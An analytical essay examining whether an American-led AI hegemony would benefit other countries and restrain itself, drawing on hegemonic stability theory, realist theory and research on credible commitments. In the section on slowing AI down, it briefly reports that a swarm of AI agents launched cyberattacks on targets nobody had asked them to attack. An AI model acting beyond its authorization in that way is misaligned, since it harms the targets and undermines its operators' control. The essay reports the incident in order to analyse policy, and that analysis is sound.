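# Would a US-led AI hegemony be benevolent and self-limiting?

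## What is claimed for an American-led AI hegemony?

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems come from a handful of companies, most of them American, with Chinese companies not far behind. Many people in Washington and in the industry expect such systems to become the main source of military and economic power within a few years. Many of them conclude that the United States should get well ahead of everyone else and stay there, alone or at the head of a group of democracies, and that this would make the rest of the world safer.

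That conclusion depends on the belief that the winner would use its power largely for the good of others and would accept limits on that power. The belief could be false even if the United States won its lead easily. It also predates AI, and the people who hold it promise quite different things.

### Hegemony, and two hopes people have of it

Hegemony means that one state is strong enough to set and enforce the main rules for the others. Unipolarity means only that one state has no peer, whether or not it sets the rules. A country with by far the strongest army in the world could leave trade, borders and other countries' disputes alone, which would be unipolarity without hegemony.

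Writers on AI also use the term "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead large enough for its holder to secure the outcomes it wants against all others and to keep that position. The United States had no peer after the Cold War, but it never had a decisive strategic advantage, since it could not get its way in Afghanistan or keep North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei thinks that AI could provide such an advantage. He runs Anthropic, one of the "frontier labs" that train the most capable models of their time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared a country three years behind in powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War.

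A hegemon is benevolent if it leaves other states and peoples better off than they would be without it. It is self-limiting if it refrains from using power it has, or binds itself so that it cannot, when no equal forces it to. A hegemon can be benevolent without being self-limiting, though people often confuse the two. In 1845 the British Parliament authorized the Royal Navy to seize Brazilian ships that it suspected of carrying slaves and to bring them before British courts, over Brazil's protests. In 1850 British warships pursued slavers into Brazilian harbors, and the trade collapsed soon afterwards. Britain did great good by overriding the sovereignty of a weaker state that could not stop it, but the good result gave no assurance about how Britain would use the same fleet next.

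### From coalition to dominance

The best-known name for this hope, "benevolent global hegemony", comes from a 1996 essay in *Foreign Affairs* by William Kristol and Robert Kagan, two conservative American writers on foreign policy. They argued that the United States should aim for such hegemony by preserving and extending the predominance it had after the Soviet Union collapsed. In their view, American power upheld an order that served the United States as well as most other countries, and allies worried more about American withdrawal than American domination. They wrote much less about limits on that power.

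Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar case for AI in the *Washington Post* in July 2024. He wrote that either the United States and its allies would spread the technology and its benefits, or authoritarian governments would hold it and use it to cement their power, with no third option. He called for a US-led coalition and wanted poorer countries to help write the rules.

Amodei set out the strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under his plan, democracies would secure the AI supply chain and deny it to adversaries. They would use the resulting military superiority as a stick and offer a share of AI's benefits as a carrot to countries that joined them. Eventually, even the adversaries would be better off accepting the bargain than continuing to compete.

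The June 2026 essay sets out the coalition's terms of membership. Members would trade chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and withhold both from adversaries. They would defend one another, align their safety rules, and coordinate on matters such as the approval of new drugs. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs but would have to renounce AI-powered repression. Democracies would join first, then any country prepared to meet the standards, and ideally the whole world. Amodei is open about wanting life outside the coalition to become less and less attractive, which would put pressure on countries to join.

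Amodei's proposed coalition would give the United States, as its leader, a reason to keep sharing beyond a promise to behave well, because the coalition grows by making membership worthwhile. But he names no body outside the United States that could hold it to the terms, and the United States would contribute the largest share of the technology.

The coalition is more plainly American in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May that describes two futures. In the one the company hopes for, Washington tightens its export controls on chips and stops Chinese labs from copying American models by harvesting their outputs. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing. Every frontier lab is in the United States, and the world economy runs on American AI. The lead deters aggression, attracts partners and gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance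 and trade.

In the paper's pessimistic scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open. Chinese models trail American ones by a few months, and Beijing deploys them faster across its economy and armed forces. Chinese hackers get deeper into other countries' infrastructure. The Chinese Communist Party gains influence as cheap Chinese data centers spread, particularly in lower-cost markets of the Global South.

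The two futures differ in who leads, but Anthropic does not vary how each leader behaves. It assumes that a democratic lead will produce democratic rules, and does not consider a future in which the United States gets its 24 months and uses them badly. It recommends closing the chip loopholes, protecting American models from copying, and promoting American AI abroad, none of which would restrain Washington.

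The Trump administration's claims are among the most focused on national interest. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan treats allies mainly as customers for American chips and models and as partners in export control, and the benefits it promises are chiefly for the American people. In September 2026, President Trump dismissed calls to slow down with the words "whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

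Anthropic expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line. Amodei also objects to treating AI as an export industry in which America "wins" by selling its products everywhere. This disagreement bears on benevolence because Amodei offers other countries membership, with duties on both sides, while the Action Plan treats them as customers. A defender of the plan can still say that other countries would gain from American dominance as a side effect, much as Kristol and Kagan expected them to gain from American arms.

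Beijing does not accept the distinction. NDTV quoted the state-backed *Global Times* accusing Amodei himself of defending Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". The newspaper is an interested party, but both versions do include the export controls it complains about.

### What Amodei concedes

Amodei, one of the main advocates of an American lead in AI, has also warned about its dangers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he ranked the actors he most fears might use AI to seize or entrench power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first and democracies with strong AI come second, ahead of other non-democratic countries with large data centers and ahead of AI companies, including his own. He wrote that "we cannot ignore the potential for abuse of these technologies by democratic governments themselves."

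His reason is that democracies have laws and customs that keep soldiers and spies from turning on the population, but AI tools need so few people to operate them that a government might get around those safeguards. He adds that some of the safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. He would forbid domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright, and he worries about armies of drones with too few "fingers on the button". He compares well-armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it.

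Most of these prohibitions protect a democracy's own citizens. To protect everyone else, Amodei proposes an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, some of which he would class as crimes against humanity, including certain offensive uses of autonomous weapons. He also admits that politics has turned against such international norms. His essay covers how Americans might stay free in much more detail than what would stop the United States from using its lead to pressure other countries.

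By September 2026 he wanted to slow down as well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier lab, with access like that of an employee.
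- Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", and would take the problem of verifying compliance seriously.

The call for global cooperation is a call for restraint that keeps the American lead in place. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insisted that no slowdown should let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he backed continued restrictions on chips. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated November, put talks with China and export controls into the same step and repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Using some of the lead to improve safety would be worthwhile, but other countries would remain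 about as dependent on American choices as before.

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Altman has also conceded that one of the two main risks of AI is the concentration of power in one person or company, though he did not include its concentration in one country.

### The argument as premises

Underneath the differences lies an argument with four premises.

1. The United States, alone or with allies, can gain a commanding lead in AI.
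2. It would use that lead in ways that leave others better off.
3. It would hold back from uses of the lead that others have reason to fear, though no equal could make it.
4. Its elections, courts, legislature and free press would survive the holding of so much power.

Anthropic gives some grounds for thinking the US can attain the lead, including an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce computing power equal to 4% of the American firm Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Even if the lead is attainable, the argument's other premises concern how the US would behave, and each needs its own evidence. A government could give the world cheap medicines and still read everybody's mail, which would satisfy the premise about benefits but break the one about restraint. Restraint is also harder to guarantee, because a state that nobody can compel has trouble making a promise that others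 can rely on.

The premise about American institutions supports the other claims about how America would behave. Altman and Amodei trust America with the lead because it is a democracy. If holding the lead made America less democratic, they would have less reason to trust it just when other countries had lost the means to resist.

### Good, or better than the alternatives?

The claim that American leadership in AI would be good has two versions. The absolute version is that an American hegemony would be benevolent and self-limiting. The comparative version is that, whatever its faults, it would be better than Chinese dominance or a world in which nobody leads. Defenders argue mostly for the comparative version, though Anthropic's hopeful picture of 2028 is an example of the absolute one.

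The comparative argument is serious, and it does not depend on America being virtuous. It starts from the premise that somebody will probably build powerful AI. Amodei thinks such AI is so simple to build, given enough data and computing power, that authoritarian states would keep going if the democracies stopped. Each generation of AI also helps to build the next, so the leader may increase its lead. If some country is likely to end up far ahead, it matters a great deal which country it is.

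China's government already runs a high-tech surveillance state and has used AI in its repression of the Uyghurs. Such governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. With enough AI, a dictatorship could do without them and might never fall. If no other country could match its power, it might also extend its rule over the rest of the world. Amodei is not confident that nuclear weapons would prevent this. AI might locate nuclear-armed submarines, or a conquest by surveillance and propaganda might proceed without a clear moment at which anyone would launch.

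A world without a leader also has dangers. Anthropic expects that closely matched labs would release models faster and test them less, and that governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A balance of power between states also does little to protect the people inside them. Amodei imagines rival blocs like those in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which cannot defeat one another but can each repress their own population.

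Even a selfish or clumsy American hegemony might correct its mistakes, because voters can remove the government, courts can stop it, and newspapers can print what it hides. An automated dictatorship probably would not correct its own, so even someone who thinks poorly of Washington could prefer an American lead.

A benevolent hegemon leaves others better off than they would be with no hegemon, so showing that the United States would be a better hegemon than China does not show that it would be benevolent. Comparing American hegemony with a leaderless world is relevant to benevolence, but for that comparison the defenders rely on a forecast about racing labs and an analogy with a novel. Neither comparison shows that the United States would limit itself.

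Preventing another country's dominance is also different from acquiring your own. Bauschard (2026), in the newsletter essay *The Race to What?*, agrees that democracies need enough capability to deter aggression and defend themselves. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", and he asks what the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last. Perhaps rough parity or a modest margin would be enough to keep China from dominating. Amodei would answer that margins in AI do not stay modest, because the leader's AI builds better AI. He may be right, but then a lead that the United States sought for defense could also grow into a decisive strategic advantage, even if nobody had argued for one.

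The list of alternatives is also short. Altman allowed for two futures, and the comparative argument usually includes three. Limits accepted and verifiable by both the United States and China would be another. Amodei thinks such limits would be hard to achieve but still wants governments to try. Until someone shows that they are unachievable, the argument can establish at most that an American lead is better than the other listed alternatives.

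The argument relies most on its weakest claim, that American mistakes are easier to undo. That claim describes the United States before it holds such power. By Amodei's own account, AI lets a government act without the cooperation of many people, and this applies to the US government as much as to China's. Correcting the mistakes would also depend on Americans. A voter in Ohio can help remove a president who abuses American citizens, but people in Nairobi or Jakarta have no vote in US elections, and the comparative argument gives them no reason to expect Americans to vote on their behalf.

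## Why would a dominant state provide benefits to others?

For an American lead in AI to leave other countries better off, the United States must act out of either goodwill or self-interest. Since the 1970s, some scholars of international relations have argued that self-interest can be enough. A state that dominates the world economy gains so much from keeping it stable that it may maintain that stability alone, and everyone else benefits too. The political scientist Robert Keohane named this idea hegemonic stability theory in 1980.

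### The missing leader of the 1930s

The theory grew out of *The World in Depression* (1973), in which Charles Kindleberger, an economist who had worked on the Marshall Plan, asked why the Great Depression was so deep and lasted so long. He concluded that no country had been stabilizing the world economy. Eichengreen and DeLong, in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, quote his summary: "In 1929, the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't." Britain had stabilized the world economy before 1914 but no longer had the means, and the United States had the means but had not taken on the role.

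Kindleberger's 1973 text named three things that a leader must do. A longer version of the passage, which the quotation site Quotewise reproduces, has five:

- keep its market open to goods that other countries are desperate to sell;
- lend abroad for the long term, steadily or, better, more in bad times;
- police a fairly stable system of exchange rates;
- get countries to coordinate their economic policies;
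- act as lender of last resort, supplying cash in a panic when nobody else will.

The last of these was missing in 1931, when a banking crisis spread from Vienna to Berlin and then to London and New York. Kindleberger (1988) recalled in *The 1930s and the 1980s* that the Bank for International Settlements tried to organize rescue loans for Austria, but it was new and too small. The Bank of England said that Britain was too weak to lend more to Central Europe. The United States and France had not yet recognized any responsibility beyond their borders. Congress had made matters worse in 1930 by passing the Hawley-Smoot tariff despite the protests of 1,028 economists, and more than forty countries retaliated.

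This history shows what can go wrong when no country leads, but also that a country strong enough to lead may not do so. According to Eichengreen and DeLong, Kindleberger found international institutions with real authority, rather than a hegemon, "the most attractive" outcome, though perhaps the least likely.

### Paying for everyone

Kindleberger treated economic stability as a public good, which means nobody can be excluded from it and one country's benefit does not reduce another's. Small countries have little reason to contribute, because their contributions hardly affect whether stability exists and they benefit from it either way. If every country reasons like this, there will be too little stability or none.

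A large state may provide a public good out of self-interest, without any goodwill, if its own share of the benefit exceeds the full cost. Suppose a public good costs 10 and yields total benefits of 20. A state that receives 60% of the benefit gets 12, so it would pay the full cost and still gain 2. The other states would get 8 for free. A state that receives 40% gets only 8, so it would lose 2 by paying alone. Unless it can get others to contribute, nobody gets the good, even though it is worth twice its cost.

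Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser had already applied this reasoning to military alliances in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). They concluded that allies would spend too little on their common defense and that the larger members would pay more than their proportional share, and they supported both conclusions with data from NATO and the United Nations. Zeckhauser later wrote that the United States was getting about as much help from its allies as it should have expected. He saw the same pattern in the oil cartel OPEC, where Saudi Arabia, the biggest producer, had to cut output disproportionately to keep the price high for all the members.

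A large contribution is therefore weak evidence of generosity, and it may not be much of a sacrifice. E-International Relations summarizes several objections to the idea that small allies exploit large ones: the biggest spender gains influence over the others, its arms industry profits, and it can use its forces for its own purposes.

### Charging for it

A state strong enough to pay for a public good by itself may also be strong enough to make others contribute. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, argued that the theory had mixed up benevolent and coercive leadership. A benevolent leader supplies the good, and all states gain. Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, explains that a coercive leader makes the others contribute and may receive most or even all of the benefits.

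Take the state that receives 60% of the benefit, and suppose that it can now tax the others:

| Tax on the others | Leader's net gain | Others' net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 11 | 13 | −3 |

The good and its cost are the same in every row. With a tax of 5, the others are still better off than they would be without the leader, so the leader is benevolent in the relevant sense. With a tax of 11, they would be better off if the good did not exist, and they pay only because the leader can punish them for refusing.

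Coercion can benefit the states being coerced. Suppose a good costs 10 and yields benefits worth 20, of which the dominant state receives only 40%, or 8. That state would not pay for the good alone, but if it could collect 3 from the others, it would supply the good and gain 1, while they would gain 9. Governments justify domestic taxes in much the same way. Whether a hegemon with the power to tax is benevolent depends on how much it takes, which is limited only by its own restraint and the ability of others to resist.

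Robert Gilpin, another founder of the theory, and Stephen Krasner both put power and security first, according to *Hegemonic stability theory* (Webb and Krasner, 1989). In their account, a hegemon promotes open trade to increase its own income and political power rather than to serve the common good, and it can entice or compel other states to go along. Those states may have good reason to object even if trade makes them richer, because it may enrich a rival more.

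This version can also explain generosity. The United States let Western Europe and Japan keep trade barriers after 1945 because it wanted them on its side against the Soviet Union. It would have less reason to make such concessions if it got so far ahead in AI that no rival could tempt its allies away.

### A good that its owner can switch off

Early work on hegemonic stability theory was mostly about trade and money, and critics soon questioned whether even these were public goods. *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (Gowa 1989) reviews the criticism. A country can open its market to one partner and close it to another, so it can exclude others from free trade. A very large country might also do better with some tariffs than with none, because it buys so much that its tariffs can push down the prices foreigners charge.

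Access to AI models is much easier to withhold. A company that runs a model on its own servers can close a single account, restrict what one user may do, or charge by the word. That makes access closer to what economists call a club good. *Thinking Historically About Mark Carney's Davos Comments About Global Public Goods*, a blog essay, gives the example of a gym, which many people can use at once but whose owner can keep non-members out. The classic works on hegemony predate AI models, so applying the idea of a club good to them is an inference, though it follows directly from how companies sell access.

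If the leader in the example can exclude others but cannot otherwise punish them, it cannot charge them more than 8, because they would go without at any higher price. But that limit can rise if the others rebuild their hospitals, offices and armies around the leader's models and let their own AI industries decline. If losing access would then leave them 12 worse off, they would pay up to 12, which is 4 more than they gained by joining. An arrangement that was good for them when they accepted it could become bad for them even if the service stayed the same.

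Competition among suppliers would limit what the United States could demand in return for access to its AI. So would models that users can download and run on their own machines, since nobody can switch those off from abroad. A commanding American lead would weaken both protections, because rival suppliers and downloadable models would be far behind.

Some benefits of AI would still be public goods. Once a laboratory publishes a mathematical proof, the formula for a vaccine or a way of making AI systems safer, anyone with the means can use it. The argument from self-interest is strongest for these goods. If American companies ran most of the world's advanced AI, Americans would suffer heavily from an AI disaster, so the US government might pay for safety research and share the results even if other countries contributed nothing. It would have no similar reason to give away access to the best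 American models.

### What happened to trade and finance

In the mid-1970s, Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner all thought American hegemony was ending, and they expected the world economy to become less open and less stable. Krasner later tested that prediction with Webb, and they found that the relative decline had been real but had then stopped. The American share of output in the OECD, a group of rich market economies, fell from 58% in 1953 to 40% in 1970 and was still 40% in 1986. The American share of the world's monetary reserves fell from half in 1950 to about 16% in 1970.

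The world economy stayed open. Trade grew 45% faster than output in the 1960s, 40% faster in the 1970s and 38% faster between 1980 and 1987. Net international bank credit rose from $12 billion in 1964 to $1,485 billion in 1985, and governments relaxed their controls on capital. But the economy also became less stable, and Webb and Krasner traced some of this instability to American decline. An Arab oil embargo failed in 1967 but another succeeded in 1973, when the United States no longer had spare oil to replace the lost supply.

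Webb and Krasner concluded that the record contradicts the theory if stability requires a hegemon and the United States had ceased to be one. A defender could say that the United States was still a hegemon, since it remained far larger than any competitor, or that decline takes a long time to have effects. But nobody had worked out how long, and a theory is hard to test if its supporters can decide afterwards whether there was a hegemon.

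Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, argued that hegemonic stability theory could not explain the delay between a hegemon's decline and the decline of cooperation, or why there were so many more international rules in his own day than at the height of British power. He offered a better explanation in *After Hegemony* (1984), arguing that institutions help governments monitor one another and reach agreements more easily. Institutions are also easier to maintain than to create, so states may keep them going after the hegemon that built them has declined. Other scholars have doubted that a single leader is needed even at the start. Hausken and Plümper (1996), in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, modeled several leading states supplying public goods together.

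Whether an American AI hegemony would count as benevolent depends partly on the alternative. If the alternative is a breakdown like that of the 1930s, the United States could take a great deal and still leave other states better off. If several powers could cooperate without a hegemon, the United States would have to treat other states much better to count as benevolent.

Monetary history also raises problems for the simple theory. Eichengreen studied the gold standard before 1914, the unstable system between the wars, and the Bretton Woods system, which tied other currencies to the dollar after 1944. He found that dominance helped explain why the systems led by Britain and the United States ran fairly smoothly, but even those systems depended on cooperation among governments. The leading state's efforts to stabilize the system also tended to undermine its ability to keep doing so.

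He also used a simple model to show why a hegemon may not punish countries that break the rules. Suppose that each devaluation costs two countries 10 between them, divided in proportion to their output, and that a country that devalues alone gains 3 at the other's expense. A country with a tenth of the combined output bears only 1 of the cost and gains 3, so it devalues. The large country could win back its 3 by devaluing too, but that would cost it another 9, so it accepts the loss. If the two countries were equal, each would bear 5 of the cost to gain 3, so neither would devalue.

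The large country in this model is lenient because using its weapon would damage a system that benefits it more than any other country. An AI hegemon that cut off one country's access to AI might lose only some customers, so it could threaten individual countries more credibly than a monetary hegemon could.

The best recent evidence for the theory comes from *Hegemonic Globalization* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2025), which compiles 77,000 international treaties signed between 1800 and 2020. Hegemons signed a disproportionate share of them, and trade between two countries tended to rise after they signed treaties with each other. An earlier version of the paper reported that countries that sign treaties with a hegemon also trade more with its other partners. Treaty-signing has fallen over the past 15 years by as much as it did during the world wars, according to *How superpowers shape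 trade* (Phillips and Martin, 2025).

The explanation that Broner and colleagues propose is less flattering to hegemons than their findings. In it, other countries align their policies with the hegemon's to gain access to its very large market. The extra trade may be worth the policy changes, but a count of treaties cannot show whether the countries that signed them liked the policies. In the model, when a rival hegemon breaks up the system, the declining hegemon and its closest allies lose the most, which suggests that they had also been gaining the most from it.

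### Who gets the larger share

Some scholars think that the United States has profited from its position more than the language of public goods implies. Mastanduno argued in *System Maker and Privilege Taker* (2009) that it has both built the international economic system and taken special privileges within it. During the Cold War, the United States usually won disputes over "adjustment", or which countries must change their policies when trade and payments get badly out of balance. It needed willing partners to win these disputes, and winning became harder after the Cold War.

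One privilege comes from the dollar. Webb and Krasner noted that only the United States could borrow large sums abroad in its own currency and create money that foreigners were willing to hold. In *America's Global Advantage*, Norrlof (2010) disputed the common view that other countries gain more from American hegemony than Americans do. She argued that American advantages in trade, money and security usually bring the United States disproportionate gains.

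Yet she also considers American hegemony broadly beneficial, and the two views are compatible. In the example, the leader that collects a tax of 5 gets 7 of the 10 in net gains, and the others are still better off than they would be without the leader. Mastanduno's evidence is more worrying for the AI case, because it suggests that American privileges depended on partners' consent, and a country that controlled the AI everyone else relied on might need less of that consent.

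### Why a winner might bind itself

A hegemon that shares benefits because it profits from doing so can stop when sharing is no longer profitable. In *After Victory* (2001), the Princeton political scientist G. John Ikenberry tried to explain why a dominant state might go further and give up some of its freedom to act. He studied the settlements that followed great wars. The winner of such a war has an enormous advantage that will probably shrink. It can dominate the losers and its weaker allies, withdraw, or offer them a bargain in which it accepts institutions that restrict how it uses its power in exchange for their acceptance of an order that suits it.

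By providing benefits, a dominant state gets an order that may outlast the peak of its power and that it does not have to impose by force everywhere. Weaker states get some protection against being dominated or abandoned. Ikenberry's main example is the period after 1945. Roland (2003) explains in a review that the United States then built two orders, one that contained the communist bloc and another that tied it to Japan and the European democracies in an open economic system.

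The bargain works best when the leader is much more powerful than the other states, because it then has more to offer and they have more to fear. It also works better among democracies. They can make firmer commitments, partly because their institutions are harder to abandon and partly because foreigners can see how they make decisions and lobby them. These conditions seem to favor an American-led coalition of democracies, and they are the best theoretical reason to expect it to limit itself.

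But the leader must also care about a future in which it is weaker. Suppose domination would bring it 12 units of benefit now and 3 later, after its advantage has faded, while accepting limits would bring it 9 in each period. Accepting limits is then the better choice, with a total of 18 rather than 15. If the leader expects its advantage to last, however, domination would bring it 12 in each period, and the total of 24 makes domination the better choice.

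The holder of a decisive strategic advantage can, by definition, keep it. If AI gave the United States such an advantage, other countries would be more eager than ever for it to accept limits, but it would have less to gain from doing so. AI might also make domination easier because, as Amodei warns, it lets a government act with the help of far fewer people. By Ikenberry's argument, then, the United States has a better reason to bind itself while it is still unsure of winning than after it has won.

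The institutions might also fail to restrain the dominant state. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's account of why winners show restraint but doubted that bodies such as NATO and the World Trade Organization really limit a hegemon's power. The Bretton Woods system gives some support to both views. For about 25 years, the United States accepted obligations it could have refused. Then in August 1971, President Nixon suspended the US promise to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold. He did not consult the countries that had built their currencies around that promise, and they could not make him keep it.

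## Is unbalanced power dangerous even in the hands of a benign state?

When Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold in 1971, he was dealing with inflation and a run on the dollar. Most of the governments that lost their claim on American gold were friendly, and he had no particular wish to harm them. Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, expect a state without an equal to hurt others from time to time even when it means well.

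Kenneth Waltz, the best-known realist of his generation, wrote in "Structural Realism after the Cold War" (2000) that unbalanced power is a potential danger to others, whoever holds it. America's founders had distrusted unchecked power at home, and Waltz saw no reason to trust it more abroad. The argument has three premises:

- A state's intentions can change while its power remains.
- A state that nobody can check pays less for its errors and ambitions.
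- Other states know this, so they cannot rely on the goodwill it shows today.

Robert Jervis argued in "Unipolarity" (2009) that power can itself change what a state wants. Even if the world already suits a state with no peer, its interests tend to grow with its reach, and it may start to treat distant problems as threats or worry that its advantage will not last. Outside pressure does little to steer such a state, so its conduct depends heavily on its own politics, beliefs and leaders.

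The premise about errors is more open to dispute. A state with strong rivals soon meets resistance when it overreaches, and expecting that resistance makes it careful. A dominant state can keep overreaching for longer, partly because other people bear much of the harm. But a dominant state also has less to fear, and fear can lead states to do a lot of damage too.

Nuno Monteiro argued in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) that unipolarity could keep the peace among great powers and still produce repeated wars between the dominant state and weak states that defied it. During the Cold War, a small country at odds with one superpower could look to the other for protection. When there is only one superpower, the small country can give in or try to arm itself, ideally with nuclear weapons, and arming makes a clash more likely.

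Christopher Layne argued in "The Unipolar Illusion" (1993) that if a state waits to find out whether the hegemon is benign, it may learn the answer too late to respond. So states build up their own strength, as France's neighbors did against Louis XIV. Layne expected new great powers to end American unipolarity between 2000 and 2010.

### Why so few states balanced against America

Layne's forecast was premature at best. China rose, but the other large economies did not form an alliance against the United States. Most were already US allies and remained so.

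William Wohlforth had predicted something like this in "The Stability of a Unipolar World" (1999). He argued that the American lead was too large for any other state to hope to take over the leadership, which removed one of the main things that great powers fight about. Only a broad coalition could match the United States, and each potential member would prefer to leave the expense to others. Most of them also had closer neighbors to worry about, and a European or Asian country that armed itself against the United States would alarm those neighbors first.

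Stephen Walt argues in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats rather than against power alone. How threatening a state looks depends on its overall power, how near it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive it seems. This explains why Western Europe sided with the United States against a weaker but nearer Soviet Union. The theory also allows for a benign hegemon, since a powerful state can lower the threat it poses by behaving well.

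These replies seriously weaken the claim that dominance always provokes resistance, but an advanced AI lead would change some of the conditions behind them. Oceans made American armies less frightening, but they would do little to slow an AI-run cyberattack or propaganda campaign. Offensive capability would also rise, and outsiders would struggle to tell what a secret AI program was for. Other countries would have to judge the US more by its perceived intentions, which can change faster than anything else on Walt's list.

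Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks argued in *World Out of Balance* (2008) that the outside forces supposed to constrain the United States, including balancing, economic dependence and international institutions, did so only weakly. If they were right, unipolarity is stable partly because other states can do little about it, which is an awkward implication of the defenders' argument. A hegemon in that position would be self-limiting only if something inside it, or a promise it had made, held it back.

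### The trouble with promises

James Fearon set out the problem with such promises in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). War destroys things, so both sides would usually prefer some peaceful bargain to fighting. They may still fail to reach one, and one reason is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping it. Robert Powell showed in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) how a large, rapid shift in power can cause this failure even when both sides know everything about each other.

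In an invented example, two countries share an income of 10 a year for two years. If they fight now, the declining country has a 60% chance of winning the whole 20, and the war costs each side 1. Fighting is therefore worth 11 to the declining country and 7 to the rising one. A peaceful split of 12 and 8 would be better for both.

But there is only 10 to hand over this year, so the declining country would have to wait until next year for the last 2. By then its chance of winning a war will have dropped to 10%. A war over the remaining 10 would bring it nothing on average after costs, so the rising country could safely refuse to pay. The declining country foresees this and fights now, because it expects 11 from war and only 10 from peace, although both countries would have been better off under the original split.

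Countries that would never consider attacking the United States face a milder version of this problem. If they let their own AI industries decline in return for guaranteed access to American models, they will have to rely on that guarantee despite having less bargaining power than when they signed.

### How the United States might demonstrate restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply this theory to AI. They suppose that the United States is on course for a decisive strategic advantage and wants to persuade its adversaries that it will not use that advantage to "trample" them, meaning to threaten their survival as countries. Patell and Guest's motive is American security, because an adversary that expected to be trampled might start a war to prevent it.

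This promise is much narrower than the self-limitation that defenders of American leadership have in mind. The United States could keep it fully and still dictate trade terms, spy on everyone, and shut off AI services when it liked. If even this promise is hard to make believable, broader ones will be harder.

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to trusting a state's promises. The "power shift" problem is that a state's behavior today is weak evidence of how it will behave once it is far stronger, and penalties that look severe today may look trivial to a country made hugely rich by AI. The "type shift" problem is that the state's aims may change after it makes a promise, either because new people take office or because those already there grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

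A state can try to back up a promise by accepting some cost. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's division of such costs into four kinds:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does good behavior spare it the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | Loss of reputation for breaking a public promise |
| Sunk | Now | No | Building a military base abroad |
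| Installment | Later | No | Maintaining that base |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it recovers some or all of it | Assets left with a third party |

Patell and Guest prove that sunk costs fail here as a signal of restraint, even though they show that a state is willing to pay for what it says. Suppose that a preventive war would cost the United States 20, and that exploiting its advantage would be worth 50 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. Suppose also that paying a sunk cost would persuade the adversary not to attack. The restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. The aggressive government would pay up to 70, because it would avoid the same war and also gain 50 from domination. Any price high enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore deter the restrained one too, so an adversary that sees the United States pay learns nothing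 about which government it faces. Installment costs have the same defect.

Tying hands can work because it makes exploitation less attractive. In the example, a penalty of 50 or more for breaking the promise would lead even an aggressive government to keep it, so the adversary would not need to know which type of government it was dealing with. But a penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if they gained from it. Other countries punish bad faith through their later dealings with the offender, and a state with a decisive advantage may not care much about those. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since a country might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt it would be enough.

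Even a penalty large enough to deter a restrained government might not deter it if it turns aggressive. In the model, the adversary holds back only if the chance of that change, multiplied by the harm of being trampled, is no greater than the harm of fighting now. If war would do the adversary 20 units of harm and being trampled would do 200, it can tolerate a chance of up to 10%. American presidential elections alone might raise the adversary's estimate of that chance above 10%.

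Reducible costs have the advantage of not relying on anyone's opinion. The United States could hand assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its word. Money is a poor choice, because the United States could wait until it got the money back and attack the next day. AI chips are better. The United States could keep a large number of them in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked someone. But there would have to be enough chips for their loss to matter to a country with powerful AI, and such a country might take them back by force.

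### Taking the option away

A stronger approach would be to make trampling impossible through what Patell and Guest call "foreclosure guarantees". The United States could build AI systems that lack the dangerous capabilities, or that refuse to use them even when their operators ask.

Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. Adversaries would also need to confirm that the systems they knew about were safe and that no others existed, which could mean inspecting or tracking much of the computing power in the United States. A system with no military abilities might still help invent a weapon. AI systems also help to build their successors, so the guarantee would have to carry over from each generation to the next. Patell and Guest warn that a method for making AI behavior permanent could lock in bad principles as easily as good ones.

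For the near term, they suggest layering several weaker measures:

- Diplomats would keep repeating and explaining the assurances, which also gives other governments a regular check on whether American aims have changed.
- AI developers would write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, and officials would need to follow a public process to remove it.
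- Presidents would appoint military and political leaders with a record of caution about force.
- Congress would get more say over first strikes and more information about secret weapons programs and covert action.

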